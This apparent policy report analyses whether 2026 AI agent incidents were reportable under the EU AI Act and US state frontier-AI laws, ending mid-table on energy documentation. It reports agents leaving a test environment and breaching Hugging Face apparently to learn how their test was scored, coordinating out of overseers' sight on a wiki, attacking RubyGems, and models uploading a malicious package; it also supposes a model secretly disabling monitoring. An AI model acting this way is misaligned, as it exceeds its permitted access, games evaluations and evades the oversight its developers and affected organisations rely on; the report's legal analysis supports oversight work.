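The EU is working on a simpler system for incident reporting, but AI incidents are not clearly part of it. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, which is separate from the amendment to the AI Act adopted in July 2026, the Commission planned a single online entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it would cover NIS2, the GDPR and the rules on financial firms' digital resilience, critical entities and digital identity. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*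 notes that AI incident reporting was not yet included. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), asked the legislators to add the AI Act and to introduce one reporting form for all the laws.

Member states have since moved away from a single EU portal. Pisonero reported for the news service Agence Europe in June that more than a dozen of them supported a compromise in which ENISA would run an information point and countries could set up their own entry points. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with Parliament would follow, so none of this is law yet. The title of the June draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the AI Act among the laws to be amended, which leaves open whether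 incident reports will be added.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission's proposal would change only where NIS2 notifications are sent, and would keep the rules on what to report and when. If the AI Act were treated similarly, providers would still have to report the same nine items by the same deadlines, so they may save less work than they hope.

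## Did the 2026 AI agent incidents have to be reported?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while their developers were testing or training them. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer had to report such an incident only if it led to one of the harms in Article 3(49) and the Act applied to the model. Lawyers disagree on both points, because most of the incidents did no obvious lasting damage and some of the agents ran on unreleased models.

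### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a significant cybersecurity breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the agents had left the test environment without human instruction. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

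The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to the unreleased model. It also describes the breach as the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has found from its models.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. The company told the Commission before it told the public, according to Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

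### The German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. Four outside researchers published a report on the activity around the start of September. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) names Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx as three of them. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own and called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's leadership had known for weeks.

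Two days after OpenAI's confirmation, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. He would not say when the Commission received it. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission also did not name the legal provision under which OpenAI filed the report.

Euractiv contradicts this account. It wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, and linked to its own earlier article on a Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Reuters quotes the same phrase from Regnier, so the two outlets may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same remarks. The Reuters version is more specific, because in it the spokesperson confirms the filing and explains what such a report should contain. TNW and PYMNTS, a financial news site,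 repeat that version without adding independent confirmation. OpenAI probably did file a report, but only the company and the Commission know when.

### The Claude incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

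By 31 July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies. Foo reports that Anthropic, too, told the Commission before going public, but this does not prove that it filed a formal incident report. The Commission does not treat all contact with a company as a formal report. For example, Euractiv reports that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI after the attack on the software registry RubyGems but did not count this as a formal report.

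### Did the incidents cause a listed harm?

The table checks the three cases and RubyGems against the four harms in Article 3(49) and against the serious cybersecurity breaches that the Code of Practice adds to them.

| Case | Effect on outsiders | One of the four harms? | Serious cybersecurity breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A break-in at another AI company, which also affected customers in the EU | Probably not | Yes |
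| German wiki | About 18,000 posts by agents on a dormant site | No | Probably not |
| Claude | Unauthorised access to several organisations | Probably not | Probably, depending on how serious each one was |
| RubyGems | Four days without new accounts, and more than 500 malicious files to remove | Probably not | Disputed |

In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that the Act's definition arguably does not cover even the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the breach did no serious harm to property. The best argument that it caused a harm listed in the definition would be that the agents reached the personal data of many people in the EU, which could infringe data protection rules on a large scale. But Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

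The incident is easier to classify as a serious cybersecurity breach, although it does not fit the Commission's guidelines perfectly. Their examples, such as the theft of a model's weights, are breaches in which the provider is the victim, whereas here the provider's model attacked another company, Hugging Face. The Code fits better because it counts cyberattacks as breaches and bases its deadlines on what the model's involvement led to. The agents also had to escape OpenAI's own test environment, which was a failure of OpenAI's security. A signatory such as OpenAI therefore had good reason to report within the Code's five days. A provider that had not signed the Code could more plausibly have refused, since the guidelines are not binding and Article 3(49) does not mention breaches.

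The case for having to report the wiki incident is much weaker. TNW reports that nobody has shown a theft or any measurable harm. Hennis, who writes for a training company, finds that the incident does not fit any of the four categories. It is also not clearly a cybersecurity breach, since people can normally edit a wiki without breaking into it.

The wiki incident might still have been a near miss. According to TNW, there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but with no concrete consequence. METR found that, a few months after the wiki posts, the agents in the Hugging Face evaluation also communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. There is no evidence that a report about the wiki would have prevented the July breach, but it would have given the AI Office an early example of agents coordinating outside their developer's control.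 The Code would have required a signatory to consider updating its Model Report, but not to file an incident report.

OpenAI may have filed a report about the wiki even though it had no duty to. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad, because the company had just said publicly that disclosure practices needed to expand. A filing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI thought the law required one.

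The RubyGems incident had a more visible effect on outsiders. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. The disruption ended, so it was not irreversible. Whether it was a serious breach depends partly on what the agents were trying to do. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit security flaws, while OpenAI says they used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

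*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. The Euractiv investigation it cites is less clear. According to the headline, OpenAI did not report the incident in line with EU rules, but the article adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv reports the spokesperson confirming only that OpenAI had filed nothing. It infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its worst incident. That would explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, but not why it would report the wiki incident, which did less harm.

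### Does the Act apply before a model is released?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models from the Act until someone places them on the market or puts them into service. ("Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, including the provider's own use.) Article 3(63) also excludes models used only for research or development before release from the definition of general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(3) treats a company as the provider of a model only if it places that model on the market. Read literally, these provisions impose no incident-reporting duty on a company for a research model that never leaves its own computers.

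The research exclusion depends on whether a developer publishes a model, not on how dangerous the model is. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the legislators did not consider how AI researchers work, because many publish their models and code online with their papers and may become liable under the Act. A university group could therefore lose the exclusion by uploading a small model, while a company could keep it for a far more powerful model that it tests in private. This makes publication a poor test of risk, although the university's model would almost certainly be too small for the incident duty to apply.

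Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, defends the literal reading. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. According to Bot Mutiny, Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Scannell does not think this is a good result, and he told MLex (2026) that the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models, particularly on cybersecurity.

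**The exception for real-world testing.** Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a test environment that its developer believed was closed. The agents acted on real companies' systems, so in an ordinary sense the tests took place in the real world. This argument is particularly strong for the Claude incidents, because the models had a live internet connection and did not have to escape.

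The argument is harder to make because Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Neither company planned a test of that kind. The legislators seem to have had in mind product trials on the public, such as a hospital piloting a diagnostic tool. A court could still decide that the exclusion only makes sense while a test is contained, but it would be relying more on the purpose of the exception than on its wording.

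**Escape as a form of release.** A Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, which Bot Mutiny also quotes. The Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, similarly told MLex that the exclusion cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

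This is a sensible policy, since people outside the laboratory need protection whether or not the developer meant to release anything. However, placing a model on the market means making it available to others in the course of business, and Hugging Face did not receive a model that it could use. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but its definition of placing on the market does not. The official's approach could also leave out attacks with effects only outside the EU, even if they reveal a fault in a model that Europeans will later use.

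In Soares, Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, attributes the problem to the Act's design as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. He says there is no agreement yet on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. He compares the question with EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue in their defence that they lost control of a product unwillingly. For AI, he asks whether it should be enough for a provider to say that it did not want the escape, or whether the authorities should examine what it did to prevent one.

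### When does a model's lifecycle begin?

The Commission has a better argument for models that a company is preparing to sell. In Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. The Commission repeated this to Soares in September, saying that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from that point until they retire the model.

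Other parts of the Act support this reading. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate systemic-risk models before first placing them on the market. These provisions would make little sense if the Act had no effect before release. On this view, Article 2(8) protects research in general, while Article 55 imposes a few specific duties on companies that intend to release a very capable model.

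The argument has two limits. First, the Code cannot extend the Act, so if Article 2(8) excludes a model, the Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking a promise in the Code. Second, the guidelines apply the early duties to models that the provider intends to place on the market. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face breach as internal-only. If the company never intended to place it on the market, the lifecycle argument does not clearly apply, even under the Commission's guidelines.

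The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Its view, based on recital 97, is that internal use counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

A one-off evaluation would be hard to describe as essential to anyone's service. The argument would be stronger if the breach affected the rights of Hugging Face's users, or if OpenAI also used the research model to write code for ChatGPT, for example, because customers would then depend on that code. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". A provider has to know within days whether it must report, so it cannot wait for the Commission to study its internal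 use of a model.

### Applying these readings to the cases

The Hugging Face breach may not depend on the unreleased model at all. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, Article 2(8) would not exclude tests of it, because the exclusion ends when a model is released. OpenAI would then have had to report any serious incident to which GPT-5.6 Sol contributed, even if the other model did most of the work. (MLex refers to "unreleased models" in the plural, so the status of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time is a fact the Commission would need to establish.)

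The Commission's rule on modifications might also cover the research model. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If OpenAI built the research model from the same run as a product it already sold, it could not easily claim that the research model was unreleased. Outsiders do not know whether the two share a pre-training run.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Both conclusions are plausible. In the breach, a named model took part alongside the secret one, and the agents clearly broke into another company. The case for a legal duty would be much weaker if a future incident involved only an internal research model, or if an agent did something alarming without breaking into anything.

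For the Claude incidents, the answer depends mainly on whether each model was on the EU market when Anthropic tested it. If it was, the testing exclusion would not help Anthropic. If it was not, but Anthropic was preparing to release it, the Commission could rely on the lifecycle argument. OpenAI's other incidents are less clear. According to TNW, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki used a released model. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it was still investigating how its agents had behaved during training, which suggests that some of the models in its earlier incidents were unfinished.

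The text of the Act gives the Commission a good case for models that are on sale or on their way to release, and a fairly weak one for models that a company intends to keep for itself. The same break-in could be reportable or not depending on the developer's commercial plans, which may change after the incident. The Commission may soon have to defend its view more fully. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027.

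### Incidents that the provider does not notice

A provider can only report what it knows about, and outsiders noticed several of these incidents first. Hugging Face detected the July breach itself. RubyGems saw the attack on its registry in May. Researchers linked that attack to OpenAI in September and wrote that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison considers two explanations, that OpenAI missed the attack in its own logs or that it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems, and finds both troubling.

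Hennis points out that watching public forums, one of the Code's optional monitoring methods, might have revealed thousands of posts on a wiki. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have let RubyGems contact OpenAI in May. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, so that investigators could check a developer's account against its logs.

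A provider that does know of an incident may still report it too late. Under the Code, it has five days from when it learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI first connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it, a report filed before OpenAI's own announcement on 21 July would have been on time. The wiki filing looks worse. If OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and the company filed only after the researchers published their findings, it would be hard to say that it reported "without undue delay". That criticism applies only if OpenAI had to report the wiki incident, which is doubtful.

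### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed the wiki incident, and published one on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will investigate and disclose them, and what each report will include. The company also published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had observed over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the framework also introduces a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

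Unlike Article 3(49), which requires harm, the framework is based on a model's behaviour. It can therefore cover events like the wiki posts, or a coding agent that deceives its developers, even if they cause no damage. Reports under Article 55 are confidential, but the framework makes the information public, so other developers can check their own models for the same behaviour.

However, the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment worth reporting and can change the rules. A public report under the framework does not replace a report to the AI Office if Article 55 requires one.

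OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows why the timing of disclosure matters as well as its scope. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before telling the government, in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. The Code's system of an initial report followed by updates would have avoided this mistake.

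Like OpenAI, Google has been slow. It took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Proposals to change the law

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have formally proposed extending the AI Act to unreleased models, though some lawmakers have called for changes. Lagodinsky came closest, telling MLex that the Commission should explain as soon as possible how it interprets the testing exclusion, and that the Act "would need to be updated" if the exclusion covered agents that escape. He sees the risk as arising when the technology exists rather than when a company offers it to the public.

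Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has focused more on enforcement and liability. He told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. He also wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies, without banning research. Jahangir (2026) interviewed him in October, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, about renewed calls for EU legislation on AI liability after the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal. Liability rules could help victims of an escaped agent claim compensation, but they would not by themselves require the developer to report the incident to the AI Office.

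California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet that state's threshold for mandatory reporting either. GovAI makes the most specific recommendations. It proposes that incident rules in the EU and the US states should cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and a trial of "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

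The EU would need to make both of GovAI's changes to coverage. Narrowing only the testing exclusion in Article 2(8) would still have left OpenAI with no clear duty to report the wiki posts, because the posts caused none of the four harms. Adding only near misses and cybersecurity breaches to Article 3(49) would still let a developer argue that its internal research model was outside the Act.

Only the Commission can formally propose such an amendment, and it has shown little interest so far. When journalists asked in September about the Anthropic chief executive's call to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

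## How do incident duties in the United States and elsewhere compare?

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report incidents. The first was the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The second was the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The third was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that the governor signed it on 6 July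 2026 and that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only its rules on safety frameworks and audits start later, so incident reporting begins in January.

California's was therefore the only one of the three in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Who has to report

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The state laws do not mention synthetic data or discarded samples, which the European Commission often counts, so the same model could have a lower total in California than in the EU. Unlike the Commission, state agencies cannot designate a model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend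 by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. The duty to report incidents applies whether or not the company has released the model or intends to, and the report forms must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The state laws thus avoid the dispute over testing and market release that makes the AI Act hard to apply to research models.

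The laws also define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers of any size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes for New York. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue has to report an incident but cannot be fined under these provisions if it does not.

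### What is a critical safety incident?

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
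4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

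These numbers make the second category very narrow. If an agent carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of equipment and hurt nobody, the attack would not qualify. The first category is also narrow, because a developer has to tell the state about stolen weights, even those of the world's most capable model, only if somebody is hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider version, which also counts the theft of weights if it leads to property damage. That version helps define which employees are protected, but does not change what the company must report.

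Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. It resembles a near-miss category, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and applies only when several conditions are met.

### Deadlines, reports and penalties

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
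| Trigger | One of the four harms in Article 3(49); the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
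| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California counts its 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by investigating further. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

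State reports can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states cover these items and the question about internal use. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must provide nine items, including a root cause analysis, and keep sending updates until they resolve the incident. New York will therefore learn of some events sooner than the AI Office, but may never receive an explanation of their cause.

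The difference in penalties is larger still. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum would be €600 million, while a first failure to report in any of the three states would cost at most $1 million. For a company that hid an incident from California, the damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the penalty.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state agencies. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but the agencies must publish anonymised summaries, or at least send them to the governor and legislature. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. California's summary may give the first official indication of how often developers use the reporting system.

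### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable in California?

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report it under any of the three definitions. The breach caused no death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. They divide this category into three elements, all of which must be present.

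**Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed the restrictions on their test environment and tried to complete OpenAI's evaluation with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task. It was not publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide their actions, and breaking a rule openly is not clearly deception. The term is also hard to apply to software if it requires intent.

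One element is that the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguably met, even though the breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out offensive cyber tasks in a closed environment. As far as they know, it had not designed the test to see whether the models would escape and attack a real company.

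Arnold and Llerena consider a materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach that causes limited financial harm falls far short of one that injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage.

The case for reporting is a little stronger on the last element than they suggest. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. An event can also demonstrate a risk without causing the harm. But the law does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, or how a developer should judge whether the increase is material. This ambiguity and the doubt about deception gave OpenAI a reasonable argument for not reporting.

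Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the test in these laws, a developer has to report only once it knows much of what an investigation would find. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has increased, until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers this gap in the law a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the breach, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

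### Proposals for a lower bar

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They would also stop making every report depend on such categories, which are hard to prove and may not cover the next incident. Developers would report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safety or security measures. Arnold and Llerena argue that a wide trigger is reasonable because the reports are so brief, and that legislators could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

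This test would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the posts on the German wiki. But "unexpected" is hardly more precise than "deceptive", and a company would have to guess what officials would find surprising. The proposal therefore depends on detailed rules. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give an agency limited power to write them, so it can add new types of event and drop those that have become well understood.

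Arnold and Llerena also want governments to know more about unreleased models. They expect companies to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The state laws already cover incidents involving unreleased models, but developers publish most information about a model only when they release it. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports on internal use, which would avoid the rush to finish an assessment just before a release. The law would have to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments find has a reason to look less carefully.

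The reports would also have to include more detail. For the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop them, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Because a regulator cannot predict every such question, Arnold and Llerena also recommend investigative powers. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and the details later.

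Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to request a root cause analysis. It probably could not lower the threshold for an incident, because the Act itself defines the term. SB 53 and SB 315 contain no general rulemaking power of this kind.

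The laws also differ on what a state may share. New York's office can share both incident reports and the summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois cover incident reports but do not mention those summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on a national security risk. They add that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn of an incident from the AI Office first.

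### Events that only one side covers

The AI Act covers far more kinds of harm. If a chatbot contributes to one user's suicide, its provider may have to report the death to the AI Office. In the three states, the developer would have to report it only if it resulted from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to the weights, and a chatbot that gives harmful answers does not clearly fit either. Serious damage to the environment and large-scale breaches of fundamental rights are also reportable only in the EU, unless they meet the states' tests for injury or property damage. Most property damage below $1 billion is likewise reportable only in the EU. The Commission reads the Act as requiring providers to report the theft of weights even if no one is injured, though the text does not clearly require this. None of the three states requires such a report.

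The EU also covers more models. An incident involving Llama 3.1 405B could be reportable in the EU, but the model is well below the states' threshold.

The state laws are broader than the AI Act in three respects. They can apply to a model that a company never intends to sell. They cover any bodily injury caused by a loss of control, while the AI Act requires serious harm to health. They also cover some deception that causes no harm. Suppose an unreleased model secretly disables its developer's monitoring while working on a tool for attacking power grids, and the developer discovers this before any harm occurs. California could require a report because the event involves both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. Under the AI Act, the developer could argue that the Act does not cover the model and that none of the four harms has occurred.

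A company that operates in both places therefore cannot use a single test to decide what to report. A single catastrophic cyberattack would probably be reportable everywhere, but smaller or earlier events are often reportable in one place and not the other.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and several drafts would do so. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill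 would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), Restrepo writes that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these by early December 2026.

Each state law also lets the state recognise federal incident rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers can then choose to follow the federal rules instead. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would recognise only federal rules that also require independent audits.

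California's experience is likely to matter most until Congress acts. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of an incident, so an early Californian interpretation of "deceptive techniques" could influence theirs, although it would not bind them.

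### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree and the same as in the three US states. Systems must also meet further conditions in the decree to be covered. Companies must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the science ministry. The article sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident, so it is closer to a duty to prepare for incidents than to the reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

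China's main reporting rules have no compute threshold. Under Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, by further training the model), and report to the authorities, whether or not the content has harmed anyone. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, also require network operators to report more serious incidents within hours. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, those rules would most clearly apply to the company whose network was attacked, and less clearly to the developer of the agents.

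### Do any of these laws cover energy use?

None of the three state laws requires a developer to record or report how much energy a model uses. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not energy use. New York's office could add reporting requirements under section 1429, but only to promote safety and transparency in line with the RAISE Act's purpose of reducing catastrophic risks. An energy record would be hard to justify on those grounds. Article 32 of South Korea's law does not mention energy either.

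The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024, which Congress did not pass, would have had a federal standards agency create a system for reporting the environmental effects of AI, including energy use. Reporting would have been voluntary, unlike the duty in Annex XI of the AI Act.

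## What must be recorded about energy use, and who can see it?

The energy duty comes from a single item in Annex XI, the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If consumption is unknown, the fallback in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex applies: a company that rented its chips and has no meter readings can estimate consumption from the number of operations, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

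The annex does not specify a unit, level of precision or method for recording energy use. Its items apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This wording might let a small developer give a rougher figure than a large one, but it is probably too vague to excuse leaving the figure out. Signatories to the Code of Practice must document all the information listed in its Model Documentation Form, but they do not have to use the form itself.

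### The energy fields in the form

The form in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, which Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led, has four fields on energy.

| Field | What the provider enters | Example in the form |
|---|---|---|
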